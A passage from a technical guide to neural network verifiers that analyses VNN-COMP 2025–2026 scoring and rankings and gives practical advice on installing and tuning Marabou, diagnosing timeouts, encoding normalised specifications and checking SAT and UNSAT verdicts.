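| PyRAT | Zonotopes with splitting | Convolutional, recurrent and transformer layers; ReLU, sigmoid, softmax and others | For ReLU networks | Usually approximate; can relate several inputs and networks |
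| nnenum | Star sets, with zonotopes and CROWN-like bounds | Fully connected and convolutional layers with ReLU; some residual connections | For ReLU networks | Exact within each star set |
| NNV | Star sets, first approximate and then exact | Convolutional, recurrent and graph networks, among others | In exact mode, for piecewise-linear networks | Exact within each star set |

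## What competition results say about which tool to choose

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run verifiers on shared sets of queries every year since 2020. Thirteen tools from 11 teams took part in 2026. α,β-CROWN won, as it had in each of the three previous years. Marabou came second in 2023 and third in 2024, but it does not appear in the 2025 or 2026 rankings.

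The rankings help a user draw up a shortlist. They are less reliable for comparing the tools on it, because a tool's score also depends on how many benchmarks it entered, how much each query counts and how well its developers tuned it.

### How the competition awards points

A benchmark is a set of related queries, each with its own time limit. According to Ladner and colleagues, a tool receives the following for each query:

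- 10 points for a correct SAT or UNSAT answer
- −150 points for a wrong answer
- 0 points for a timeout, an error or "unknown"

If two tools disagree, the one that answered SAT has to supply a valid counterexample. An UNSAT answer doesn't require a proof and counts as correct unless another tool supplies a valid counterexample.

The organisers then convert a tool's points on each benchmark into a score:

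score = 100 × (the tool's points) / (the best tool's points).

A tool with negative points scores zero. The overall score is the sum over all benchmarks.

For example, nnenum answered 841 of the 1,080 queries correctly in safeNLP, a benchmark of networks that classify sentences. It also gave 54 wrong answers, which left it with 8,410 − 8,100 = 310 points. The best tools had 10,800, so nnenum scored 2.9. Without the wrong answers, it would have scored 77.9.

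The competition has given no extra points for speed since 2023. On the first ACAS Xu query in 2026, nnenum took 1 second and NNV took 98, and both received 10 points. The time limits for a whole benchmark should add up to at most six hours, which left 116 seconds for each of the 186 ACAS Xu queries.

Each team chooses one of three Amazon cloud machines that cost the same to rent. One has 64 virtual processors and no GPU. The other two have a GPU but only 8 or 32 virtual processors. In 2026, 10 of the 13 tools ran on a machine with a GPU.

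The participants also vote on the benchmarks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of them vote for it, and the extended track if at least one does. In 2026, the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, and the extended track had 6 benchmarks with 245 queries. Voting probably favours benchmarks that many tools can already handle.

### The results for 2025 and 2026

The table combines the 2026 results with the 2025 scores from Kaulen and colleagues. The last three columns are for 2026. The highest possible score in the regular track was 2,400 in 2026 and 1,600 in 2025, when there were only 16 benchmarks.

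| Place in 2026 | Tool | Score in 2026 | Score in 2025 | Accepted UNSAT answers | Accepted SAT answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,566.9 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | – | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,228.4 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,430.2 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 796.4 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
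| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 987.2 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | – | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | – | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | – | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | – | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 740.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 593.3 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | – | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN achieved 98% of the highest possible score in both years. NeuralSAT fell from 89% to 72%, and PyRAT stayed at about 76%. The first three places in the 2026 extended track also went to α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, in that order.

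The large gap between the top two tools and the rest is unlikely to be due to the scoring method. The gap between α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck is much less reliable. α,β-CROWN settled only 56 more queries than Vibecheck, and 39 of the 65 points between them come from a single traffic-sign benchmark, where α,β-CROWN found 14 more counterexamples.

The separate columns for SAT and UNSAT matter to anyone who mainly wants proofs. n2v ranks fourth in accepted SAT answers but tenth in UNSAT answers, so it is evidently much better at finding violations than at ruling them out.

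### Marabou's record

| Year | Tools ranked | Marabou's place | Best tool without a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 2 | Marabou (2nd) |
| 2024 | 8 | 3 | PyRAT (2nd) |
| 2025 | 7 | not ranked | PyRAT (3rd) |
| 2026 | 13 | not ranked | SuperSimple (9th) |

*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) lists Marabou second, ahead of PyRAT and NeuralSAT. One of the seven tools, FastBATLLNN, handles only one special type of network, so Marabou had five general-purpose rivals. Marabou also had a soundness problem that year on the vision transformer benchmark. After computing bounds, it passed the verification query to Gurobi, which could report that no solution existed when there should have been counterexamples.

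In 2024, Marabou again ran without a GPU and came third, behind α,β-CROWN and PyRAT. PyRAT, nnenum and NNV also ran without GPUs, and these four tools took second to fifth place. The tools in sixth to eighth place all used GPUs, so using one did not guarantee a good result that year.

It is unclear which version of Marabou competed in 2024. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, by Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), lists the same code commit for Marabou as the 2023 report. Marabou's developers may have submitted the same program twice or reused the old description. The 2024 text repeats the warning about vision transformers, although Marabou's list of benchmarks for that year doesn't include them. CORA's entries for 2024 and 2025 also share a commit, even though its developers describe a different method in 2025. Marabou's third place is therefore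 uncertain evidence about version 2.0.

The reports for 2025 and 2026 do not explain Marabou's absence. One of the eight teams that submitted tools in 2025 withdrew during the evaluation, but Kaulen and colleagues do not name it. Marabou's developers contributed a benchmark that is still in use, on handwritten digits distorted by a generative model. Six tools solved all 72 of its queries in 2026.

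No recent competition results show how Marabou compares with the current leaders. Its rankings in 2023 and 2024 show that it was among the best tools for users without a GPU, but the other tools have changed since. The competition also gave Marabou no credit for its flexible linear constraints, because until 2026 every query had to be expressed in VNN-LIB 1.0.

### A benchmark that a tool skips counts as zero

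The overall score rewards tools that support many kinds of network. This makes it misleading for someone who needs to verify only one kind.

Bright, from the University of Kent, supports fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs. In 2026 it entered 11 of the 24 regular benchmarks and came seventh, more than 800 points behind PyRAT, which came third. On those 11 benchmarks alone, however, Bright scored 1,000.5 and PyRAT 995.4, so the competition results give no reason to prefer PyRAT to Bright for an ordinary ReLU network.

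α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck would rank at the top in almost any selection of these benchmarks, but much of NNV's lead over Bright comes from benchmarks that Bright did not enter. On the 11 that both entered, NNV scored about 800. A user should therefore add up the scores for the benchmarks closest to the intended application.

### How much each query counts

Every benchmark is worth up to 100 points, regardless of its size. The cersyve benchmark has 12 queries about safety certificates for control systems, so each is worth more than 8 points, while a safeNLP query is worth less than 0.1. This scoring stops large benchmarks from dominating the ranking, but it lets a handful of queries change the order.

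A tool scores 100 on a benchmark when no other tool does better, even if it leaves some queries unsolved. α,β-CROWN scored 100 on the traffic signs benchmark by finding counterexamples for 36 of the 45 queries. The networks in this benchmark use the sign function, and no tool proved any property of them. α,β-CROWN also scored 100 on the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, although it left 22 of the 60 queries unsolved.

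Scores are scaled to the best tool's result, so one tool's results can lower everyone else's scores. ACT, a framework from the University of New South Wales, returned UNSAT for all 200 queries about vision transformers. The next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123 and so scored 61.5 instead of 100.

The competition had no good way to test ACT's answers on this benchmark, though they may all be correct. The benchmark's creators had removed images for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the remaining queries may not expose an unsound verifier. ACT gave ten wrong answers on two other benchmarks. Leaving ACT out of this benchmark would not have changed any tool's overall place, but it could have in a closer contest.

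### What the penalty does and doesn't prevent

A wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones, so a tool that guesses UNSAT still gains points on average if fewer than one guess in 16 is wrong. A tool that gave a false proof every 20 queries would therefore gain points, but it would be unacceptable in a safety application.

SobolBox samples inputs, starts an optimiser from the most promising ones, and reports UNSAT if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". In 2026, SobolBox still received credit for 204 of them and scored 100 on two benchmarks.

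The zero floor also limits the penalty for wrong answers. In 2025, the organisers scored the results a second time, accepting counterexamples that missed the required output by up to one millionth. This made 382 of SobolBox's previously accepted UNSAT answers wrong, but its score fell only from 593.3 to 529.0. Most of these answers were probably on a few benchmarks where its score had already reached zero.

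A few wrong answers can greatly reduce the score of a tool that otherwise does well. In 2026, NeuralSAT answered 963 safeNLP queries correctly, but 86 wrong answers reduced its score on the benchmark to zero. Eight wrong answers had the same effect on SoundnessBench. If NeuralSAT had returned "unknown" in these 94 cases, it would have scored about 1,866 overall and overtaken PyRAT for third place.

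A wrong answer can be either a false proof (an incorrect UNSAT answer) or a SAT answer with a missing or invalid counterexample. Agate's developer, for example, says a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. Users can detect an invalid counterexample by running the network on it, but this doesn't work for a false UNSAT answer. Anyone considering a tool with wrong answers can check the published results to see which kind they were.

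### Easy, hard and selected queries

Some benchmarks no longer distinguish between the better tools. In 2026, nine tools solved all 60 LinearizeNN queries, and seven solved all 62 queries about networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts. α,β-CROWN solved every query in 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks.

SuperSimple's results help show how difficult the queries are. Konstantin Kaulen made the tool deliberately basic. It runs an attack, tries CROWN's bounds with fixed and then adjustable slopes, and stops if these fail, without ever splitting a query into cases. It still solved 1,551 of the 3,373 queries (46%) without a GPU, and 149 of the 150 on one malware detection benchmark. For queries that SuperSimple can solve, the choice among the leading verifiers hardly matters.

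Other benchmarks consist of queries that their creators selected to be hard. The developers of α,β-CROWN removed images that plain CROWN could verify from their CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision transformer benchmarks. SuperSimple proved none of the remaining properties on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet. A tool's success rate on such a benchmark is a poor predictor of how often it would succeed on randomly chosen images.

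Challenging Certified Training shows how much a solver's competition results can differ from its results on a wider set of queries. Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries, 10,000 for each of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. It timed out on 5% of them overall and on 14% for one network. Many of the others were probably trivial, because the networks misclassify between 15% and 59% of the original images. For the competition, he chose ten queries per network, including three that had timed out and three that had taken more than 100 seconds. α,β-CROWN failed to solve 37% of these, with an average time limit of six minutes.

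ReLUSplitter makes hard queries from easier ones. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen developed it because they found many existing queries too easy or too hard to be useful for comparing modern verifiers. Given a network and a property, it builds another network that computes the same function but has more ReLUs with undecided phases.

A small example shows why this is possible. Suppose a ReLU's input b always lies between 1 and 3. The ReLU is then always active and needs no case split. But over this range, its output b could also come from

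2 + ReLU(b − 2) − ReLU(2 − b),

which has two ReLUs that can each be active or inactive. The function has not changed, but a verifier now has more cases to consider and looser bounds.

The 2026 benchmark modified queries from ACAS Xu and three sets of image queries. It also included some of the original queries, and allowed three times as long for the modified ones. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved all 120 queries, so even these results don't show which of the two leaders is better. NeuralSAT and ACT solved 108 each, PyRAT 94, Bright 82 and NNV 57. Two networks that behave identically can therefore differ in how hard they are to verify, and the size of the difference depends on the tool.

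### Tuning and familiar benchmarks

Competition scores mostly show what a tool can do when an expert sets it up, and a new user may get considerably worse results. Developers choose their own tool's settings, and they know most of the benchmarks well because many return year after year. NNV's developers say they adapt its approach to each benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team publishes its competition version separately and asks people to use it only to reproduce the competition results. NeuralSAT's developers, however, say their tool needs no tuning.

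Many benchmarks also come from the competitors themselves. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to create seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026. This doesn't seem to explain its victory, since the tool scored 100 on each of the other 17 and lost points only on three of those seven. Without the seven benchmarks, the top four tools would be in the same order.

In a Leiden University study, *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) avoided some of these problems by testing verifiers as a user would, without having the developers adapt them. They compared several verifiers on local robustness queries about 79 networks and found that different verifiers did best on different queries, so running several could work better than relying on one.

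The competition results now seem to conflict with the Leiden study. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved at least as many queries as any other tool on every benchmark except the vision transformers and TinyImageNet, where it was one query behind Vibecheck. The results differ partly because the Leiden study tested older versions of the tools. Expert tuning may also contribute, and it can hide weaknesses that a new user would encounter. The competition also ignores speed within the time limit, unlike the Leiden study. The fastest tool still varied from query to query in 2026, even within ACAS Xu. The Leiden result remains a good reason to try more than one tool, but it doesn't show that the current leaders are only average on most problems.

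### How large a network the tools can handle

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the properties set for VGG-16, with an average time limit of 20 minutes. Some of these properties allow changes to only one pixel and others allow changes to every pixel, so the result doesn't show that the tool could verify VGG-16 for any reasonable input range.

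The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller. Their creators kept them shallow and narrow and replaced one type of normalisation layer because transformers are so hard to verify. The table compares several benchmarks by size and by the number of queries that two tools solved in 2026:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
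| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 15 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 177 | 110 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 119 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 36 | 1 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 70 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 | 8 |

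A network's number of parameters is again a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved anything about the drone controller, which has 275 parameters, while four tools each proved at least 15 properties of the much larger VGG-16. The controller's queries cover large regions of possible states, while many of the VGG-16 queries may allow only tiny changes to the input.

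The number of inputs can also be misleading. Four tools solved all six queries in a Collins Aerospace benchmark with 1.2 million inputs, but every answer was SAT, so the tools only had to find counterexamples. A claim that a verifier "scales to" a certain size is therefore incomplete without the input range and the number of UNSAT answers.

### Networks that control a system over time

VNN-COMP mostly tests how well tools verify properties of a single pass through a network. A few benchmarks, such as the drone controller, include a model of the physical system in the network, but the verifier still checks one fixed function rather than following a vehicle through a series of decisions.

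A separate competition, ARCH-COMP, covers continuous systems and hybrid ones, which combine continuous motion with discrete changes. One of its categories is for systems with neural network controllers. CORA and NNV can also analyse these systems, so their VNN-COMP rankings don't reflect everything they can do. Someone who wants to show that a controlled vehicle never leaves its lane should start with the ARCH-COMP results.

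### Comparing tools on one's own problem

A small comparison on a user's own queries is worth more than a difference of a few places in the ranking. It can take a few days, most of which is computing time:

1. **Choose three or four tools.** Leave out any that can't read the network's layers or express the property. Check the licences as well. NNV and CORA need MATLAB, PyRAT is closed source with a free academic licence, and α,β-CROWN needs Gurobi for some benchmarks. Marabou belongs on the list if the queries have unusual linear constraints or if there is no GPU. SuperSimple is a useful baseline because it needs no licence and shows how many queries are easy.

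2. **Draw the queries at random.** Take about 100 from the set that actually needs answers, without filtering out the easy ones. If the input range is adjustable, include several sizes. Add a few queries with known answers, such as an input that the network is known to misclassify.

3. **Set aside some queries for tuning.** Use perhaps 30 to find good settings and spend the same amount of time on each tool. Compare the tools only on the other 70, first with their default settings and then with the tuned ones. The difference shows how much a tool depends on expert knowledge.

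4. **Run everything on the machine that will do the real work.** Use a time limit that would be acceptable in practice. Start-up times in 2026 ranged from about 1 second for nnenum to 11 seconds for ACT, which matters if there are thousands of short queries. Ladner and colleagues have published the competition's evaluation platform, which can run the tools on a local server in the same way as in the competition.

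5. **Record the answer and the time for every query.** Count SAT, UNSAT, timeouts and errors separately. Run the network on every counterexample, and investigate every case in which one tool answers SAT and another UNSAT. A confirmed false proof should normally rule a tool out, however many other queries it solves.

6. **Compare the tools query by query.** Suppose tool A solves 50 of the 70 queries and tool B solves 46. If A alone solved 5 and B alone solved 1, the evidence for A is weak. Two equally good tools would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. If A alone solved 14 and B alone solved 10, the totals are the same, but running both tools would settle 60 queries instead of 50.

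If two tools do about equally well, the user can choose the one that is easier to install and maintain, or keep both and run the second only on queries that the first does not solve.

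## Installing, tuning and integrating a verifier

Marabou is one of the simpler verifiers to set up because it needs no GPU or paid software. Tuning it for the best performance takes more work, as does making sure that a query matches an engineer's requirement.

### Installing Marabou

The command `pip install maraboupy` installs both the command-line program and the Python interface. As of November 2025, the newest package was version 2.0.0, which needs Python 3.8 to 3.11. Someone with a newer Python can create a separate environment with Python 3.11. The package runs on Linux and macOS with x86-64 processors. Recent Macs have ARM processors, so they need a version built from source or Apple's emulation. Marabou's developers no longer support Windows, but the Linux package should work in the Windows Subsystem for Linux.

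Building from source requires a C++ compiler and CMake 3.16 or later. After downloading the repository, the user runs these commands inside it:

```
mkdir build
cd build
cmake ../
cmake --build .
```

Users can include Gurobi in a source build by adding `-DENABLE_GUROBI=ON` to the third command. Marabou's package page recommends this for the best running time, because Gurobi then replaces Marabou's own simplex engine. The instructions there are for Gurobi 9.5.1, and the user has to recompile Gurobi's C++ library first. Without Gurobi, Marabou has no MILP mode and only three of its seven methods for tightening bounds. The pip package is therefore good enough for learning the tool and running easy queries, but a source build is worth considering for hard ones.

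Marabou has a modified BSD licence, which lets companies use and change it, even in closed-source products, as long as they keep the copyright notice. Gurobi is commercial software with free licences for academics.

The small example network provides a quick test of the installation. The query y ≥ 2.5 should return UNSAT, and y ≥ 1.5 should return SAT with an input whose output is at least 1.5. Preprocessing alone can settle the first query, so it's worth running one of the ACAS Xu samples from the repository as well.

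### Documentation, maintenance and GPU support

Marabou's online documentation is a poor guide to the current version. According to the *Installation* page, users must build the tool from source, can do so on Windows, and can use Python 2.7. The package page contradicts the first two points, and the current package doesn't support Python 2.7. In July 2026, Isac was still calling the Python documentation outdated. His tutorial and the scripts in the repository's `maraboupy/examples` folder are better places to start. Version 2.0 lets users write constraints in a more readable form, such as `network.addConstraint(Var(y) >= 2.5)`.

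Marabou is still being developed, despite the state of its documentation. In 2024, Wu and colleagues planned to add clause learning, support for series of similar queries, and GPU support. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) tested the most recent version of Marabou, which included clause learning through PICID. The pip package probably predates this feature, so users who want it will likely have to build from source. Elsaleh and colleagues have published a way to reuse clauses between queries, but it may not be part of the standard release.

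Marabou does not seem to support GPUs yet. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas* and *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, both from July 2026, still describe it as a CPU-based verifier.

*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026), co-written by one of Marabou's developers, presents a C++ program that computes CROWN bounds with adjustable slopes. Earlier implementations of this method were only available in Python, which made them awkward to call from verifiers written in C++ or MATLAB, so Luna could be easier to integrate. On the 2025 competition benchmarks that Luna supports, its bounds were similar to or tighter than those of the library behind α,β-CROWN, and it took less time overall. Luna is separate from Marabou, supports fairly few layer types and does not split queries into cases, so it doesn't replace a complete verifier.

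### What the other tools require

The table shows the hardware each team chose for the 2026 competition and the external licences that Ladner and colleagues list. Marabou did not take part, so its row gives its normal requirements.

| Tool | Hardware | External licence |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou | CPU | None; Gurobi optional |
| α,β-CROWN | GPU; also runs on a CPU | Gurobi for some benchmarks |
| Vibecheck | GPU | None |
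| PyRAT | GPU; CPU in 2025 | Closed-source CEA licence |
| NeuralSAT | GPU | Gurobi |
| NNV | GPU | MATLAB |
| CORA | GPU | MATLAB |
| n2v | GPU | None |
| Bright | GPU | None |
| nnenum | CPU | None; Gurobi optional |

"None" refers only to external software, so a company should also check the tool's own licence. The hardware column can overstate what a tool needs. In 2025, for example, NNV used the GPU only in its statistical mode, according to its developers' description in the report by Kaulen and colleagues.

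α,β-CROWN's developers publish settings for individual benchmarks. The file for ACAS Xu has 17, including the number of subproblems to process at once, the number of gradient steps for the slopes, and the rule for choosing which input to split. A new user can start tuning from the file for the most similar benchmark and change a few settings at a time. If the GPU runs out of memory, the first setting to reduce is the number of subproblems processed at once.

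NeuralSAT entered all 16 regular benchmarks in 2025 and came second, which supports its developers' claim that it needs no tuning. But they knew many of these benchmarks when they chose the default settings, and there seems to be no independent test on unfamiliar problems. NeuralSAT also gave 94 wrong answers in 2026, so being easy to use doesn't make it reliable.

### What to do when a run times out

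A timeout alone doesn't show why a query is hard. Changing one thing at a time, starting with the easiest change, can narrow down the cause.

An attack is the first thing to try because it may find a counterexample in seconds. A common one, projected gradient descent, starts at a random allowed input, follows the gradient towards a violation, and moves back into the allowed range whenever it leaves. It can restart from many points, and α,β-CROWN's settings for ACAS Xu specify 10,000 restarts. Even a failed attack helps show how tight the bounds must be for a proof. If the threshold is 2.5 and the highest output found is 2.49, the property holds only narrowly, if at all, and a proof will need very tight bounds. If the highest output found is 2, looser bounds may be enough.

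The next test is to run the same query on a much smaller input range. If it still times out, the size of the range isn't the main problem. The property may be close to failing even at the centre, or the network may contain a layer that the tool handles badly. If the smaller query finishes quickly, the user can enlarge the range step by step to see where the time rises sharply. A proof for a smaller range is still valid, though it covers fewer inputs.

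For a network with few inputs, the user can also cut the original range into parts and verify each one. In the small example, CROWN's linear bounds can't prove y < 2.5 on the whole box, because they give y ≤ 3. Cutting the range of x1 at 0.5 is enough to fix this:

- For x1 between −1 and 0.5, the bound is y ≤ 2.15.
- For x1 between 0.5 and 1, the bound is y ≤ 2.4.

The position of the cut matters because cutting at 0 leaves a bound of about 2.67 on the upper part, which would then need another cut. The parts must cover the whole range without gaps, and the solver must return UNSAT for every part. Splitting the range rarely helps with images, as Marabou's parallel experiments showed.

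One way to check for loose bounds is to vary the output threshold. If the lowest threshold a tool can prove is far above the highest output that an attack has found, either the tool's bounds are loose or the attack has missed a higher output. Another sign of loose bounds is a large number of ReLUs whose phase is still undecided before the search begins.

To tighten bounds in Marabou, the user can build it with Gurobi and turn on tightening based on linear programs or MILPs. In α,β-CROWN, the user can allow more gradient steps for optimizing the relaxation slopes. Both options take more time at each point in the search, so they shorten the total run only if they remove enough branches.

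If the bounds look reasonable but the search tree keeps growing, a different splitting rule may help. Isac lists several for Marabou, including `--branch polarity`, which gives priority to balanced splits, and `--branch babsr`, which estimates how much each split would improve the bounds. If the running time varies greatly between rules or random seeds, the order of the splits matters, so it is worth trying several at once. If every rule fails in a similar way, the bounds or the network are more likely the cause.

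More processors help when the query is only moderately too hard. Going from 8 to 64 cores makes a search at most about eight times as fast, which won't rescue a query that would take a thousand times the limit. A split-and-conquer run on 64 cores could look like this:

```
./Marabou example.onnx example.vnnlib --snc --num-workers=64 \
  --initial-divides=6 --initial-timeout=60 \
  --num-online-divides=2 --timeout-factor=1.5
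```

Marabou then creates 2⁶ = 64 parts with a limit of 60 seconds each. It divides every unfinished part into 2² = 4 and gives the new parts 90 seconds each. The package page recommends the portfolio mode instead for fewer than about 30 threads, but a user who expects UNSAT should try both modes. Isac notes that split-and-conquer can't be combined with proof certificates.

A second verifier may succeed where the first failed. The Leiden thesis chapter *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* reports that nnenum and PeregriNN both did well on fully connected networks in the 2022 competition, but each solved many queries the other did not. Switching is especially sensible if the first tool relies on a CPU and the network is large.

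The last resort is to change the network. Pruning removes neurons that contribute little, and Wu and colleagues describe methods that use Marabou to guarantee that the outputs change by at most a chosen margin e. A proof about the pruned network N′ can then carry over to the original network N:

if |N(x) − N′(x)| ≤ e and N′(x) < 2.5 − e for every allowed x, then N(x) < 2.5.

The drawback is that proving the margin also requires verification, which may be hard on a large network.

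Retraining can make a much bigger difference, as certified training did in the experiments by Tjeng and colleagues. But it often reduces accuracy somewhat, and the proof applies only to the retrained network. Teams that know they'll need a proof should therefore consider verifiability before training the network they'll deploy.

### From engineering requirements to normalised numbers

Engineers state requirements in terms of distances, speeds and angles, but a verifier works with lists of rescaled numbers. Wu and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. It's a common source of the normalisation mistakes that can lead to a false proof.

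MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how many conversions even a simple requirement can need. The requirement is that the network advises "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is sufficiently far away. Someone first has to decide what "sufficiently far" means in feet. The competition's version of the network then expects each distance in the form

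(distance − 19,791.091) / 60,261,

so 30,000 feet becomes about 0.169. The angles and speeds have their own constants. MathWorks' version of the network uses a different scale, so the example also adjusts the weights of the first and last layers. Its outputs have the opposite sign too, which means that one of α,β-CROWN's settings has to change from "max" to "min". A mistake in any of these steps could produce a correct answer to the wrong question.

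Vehicle and CAISAR reduce this risk by letting the user include the normalisation in the specification. Suppose again that the small example network receives two sensor readings, r1 and r2, which the system rescales from the range 0 to 100 by x = (r − 50)/50. An engineer wants y to stay below 2.5 whenever the two readings add up to at most 120. Since r = 50x + 50, the condition on the readings becomes

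50·x1 + 50·x2 + 100 ≤ 120, or x1 + x2 ≤ 0.4.

The query consists of this inequality, the original input box and y ≥ 2.5. With a specification tool, the engineer writes the requirement in terms of r1 and r2, and the software does the algebra and the negation.

Vehicle's *Verifier Backends* lists Marabou as the only supported verifier. Marabou's flexible constraints were one reason for this choice, and packaging was another. Vehicle's developers rejected α,β-CROWN in April 2023 for "Limited compatibility, no versioning or distribution", because it had no PyPI package and its installation script worked only on Ubuntu 22.04. That judgement is more than three years old, so it is weak evidence about α,β-CROWN today.

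CAISAR can pass queries to several verifiers, and it detects Marabou automatically if the user installed it with pip. The release notes for version 2.0, on the package page *caisar*, describe an ACAS Xu specification with explicit functions that normalise inputs and convert outputs back. When a requirement involves several networks, CAISAR can combine them and parts of the specification into a single ONNX file. More verifiers can then check the requirement, but the file they check is no longer the deployed one. Users can install CAISAR through Docker, Nix or opam, the OCaml package manager.

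Neither tool can detect whether the normalisation in the specification matches the one in the deployed software. If a team retrains the network and updates the constants in only one place, the proof won't apply to the deployed system. A simple safeguard is to store the constants in one file that both programs read, and to compare the two normalisations on a few recorded inputs.

### Evidence of use in industry

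MathWorks' interface to α,β-CROWN, available since MATLAB R2026a, is the clearest sign of commercial interest. It lets engineers verify ONNX and PyTorch networks in software many of them already use. The function in the ACAS Xu example takes input boxes and the correct labels, so it suits robustness queries but not conditions that link inputs to outputs. Using a GPU requires a separate licence for MATLAB's Parallel Computing Toolbox.

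Most of the case studies come from aerospace. They include the original ACAS Xu work, Elbit's wildfire detector and a 2023 study, cited by Wu and colleagues, in which Liu, Cofer and Osipychev verified an aircraft collision avoidance network with Marabou. These studies show that the tools can handle industrial problems, but they are weak evidence of routine use. Marabou's developers took part in much of the published work with the tool, so it's unclear how well an engineering team would do without them. The US Federal Aviation Administration, Ford, Siemens and other organisations have funded the project, but that doesn't show that they use Marabou in their products.

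There seems to be no survey or user study of people who work with neural network verifiers. Claims that one tool is easier to use than another therefore rest mostly on developers' descriptions and individual experience. Researchers have studied users of other verification tools, and their methods could be applied here:

- *Understanding the Usability of Cryptographic Verification Tools* (2026) surveyed users about learning the tools, writing models, understanding error messages and debugging failed proofs.
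- *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023) surveyed engineers and tested a group of participants before and after an intervention at Bosch.
- *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025) interviewed 30 people who prove properties of ordinary programs, and 17 of them had helped to develop tools that they used.

If developers make up a similar share of the users of neural network verifiers, a survey would have to recruit outsiders deliberately, or it would miss many of the difficulties a new team faces.

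## Checking that a verdict is right

Verifiers are complicated programs, and most use floating-point arithmetic, so a verdict can be wrong even when the query is right. Users can check a SAT answer by replaying the counterexample, but checking an UNSAT answer requires a proof certificate. Without one, users have to rely on indirect evidence that the verifier is reliable.

### Replaying a counterexample

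To check a counterexample, the user confirms that the input is in the allowed range, runs the network on it, and confirms that the output meets the query's condition. This is quick, but rounding can make the result unclear when the output is very close to the threshold.

Suppose we check whether the small example network can output y ≥ 2.0000005. The true maximum is 2, so the correct answer is UNSAT. However, many solvers treat a constraint as satisfied if it is violated by no more than a small tolerance, such as 0.000001. Such a solver could return SAT with the input (1, 0), because y = 2 misses the threshold by only 0.0000005. Running the network on this input gives y = 2, which shows that the input is not a counterexample.

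Rounding can also push the input itself outside the range the query allows. If a query requires an input of at most 0.1 and the solver returns 0.1, storing that value as a 32-bit floating-point number rounds it up to about 0.1000000015. The user can move the input just inside the range and run the network again.

Rounding can also make a genuine counterexample fail on replay. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same input could produce slightly different outputs on different hardware. A counterexample could therefore violate the property on the machine where the solver found it but not on the machine used to check it.

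The user can check a borderline case by rerunning the query with a stricter threshold, such as one 0.001 higher. If the solver finds a counterexample that passes replay at that threshold, rounding is unlikely to explain the violation. If it returns UNSAT, any violation is smaller than 0.001, and the user has to decide whether that matters.

### How the competition treats near misses

These hardware differences were the reason why Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 competition twice, once without a tolerance and once with a tolerance of 0.000001 on the outputs. The table shows the results for the regular track:

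| Tool | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, with tolerance | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | +33.1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | −70.1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | −9.9 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | −32.6 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | −99.1 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | −64.3 |

The tolerance raised the number of wrong answers from 62 to 495. The number of accepted SAT answers stayed the same for every tool, so all 433 additional errors were UNSAT answers that a near-miss counterexample now contradicted. SobolBox gave 382 of them, and NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA and NNV gave the other 51.

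Some of those 51 answers may have been correct. On the query y ≥ 2.0000005, for example, (1, 0) would count as a counterexample under the tolerance, and a tool that correctly answered UNSAT would be penalised. The 51 answers are therefore weak evidence of bugs, but they do show that many competition queries have extremely narrow margins.

Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance changes the problem, so that two contradictory answers can both count as correct. For 2026, they required the input to satisfy the query exactly and ran the network in fixed versions of ONNX and ONNX Runtime on a CPU. The result depended on the network's output in this run:

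- If the output met the condition exactly, the SAT answer was correct, and any tool that had answered UNSAT was wrong.
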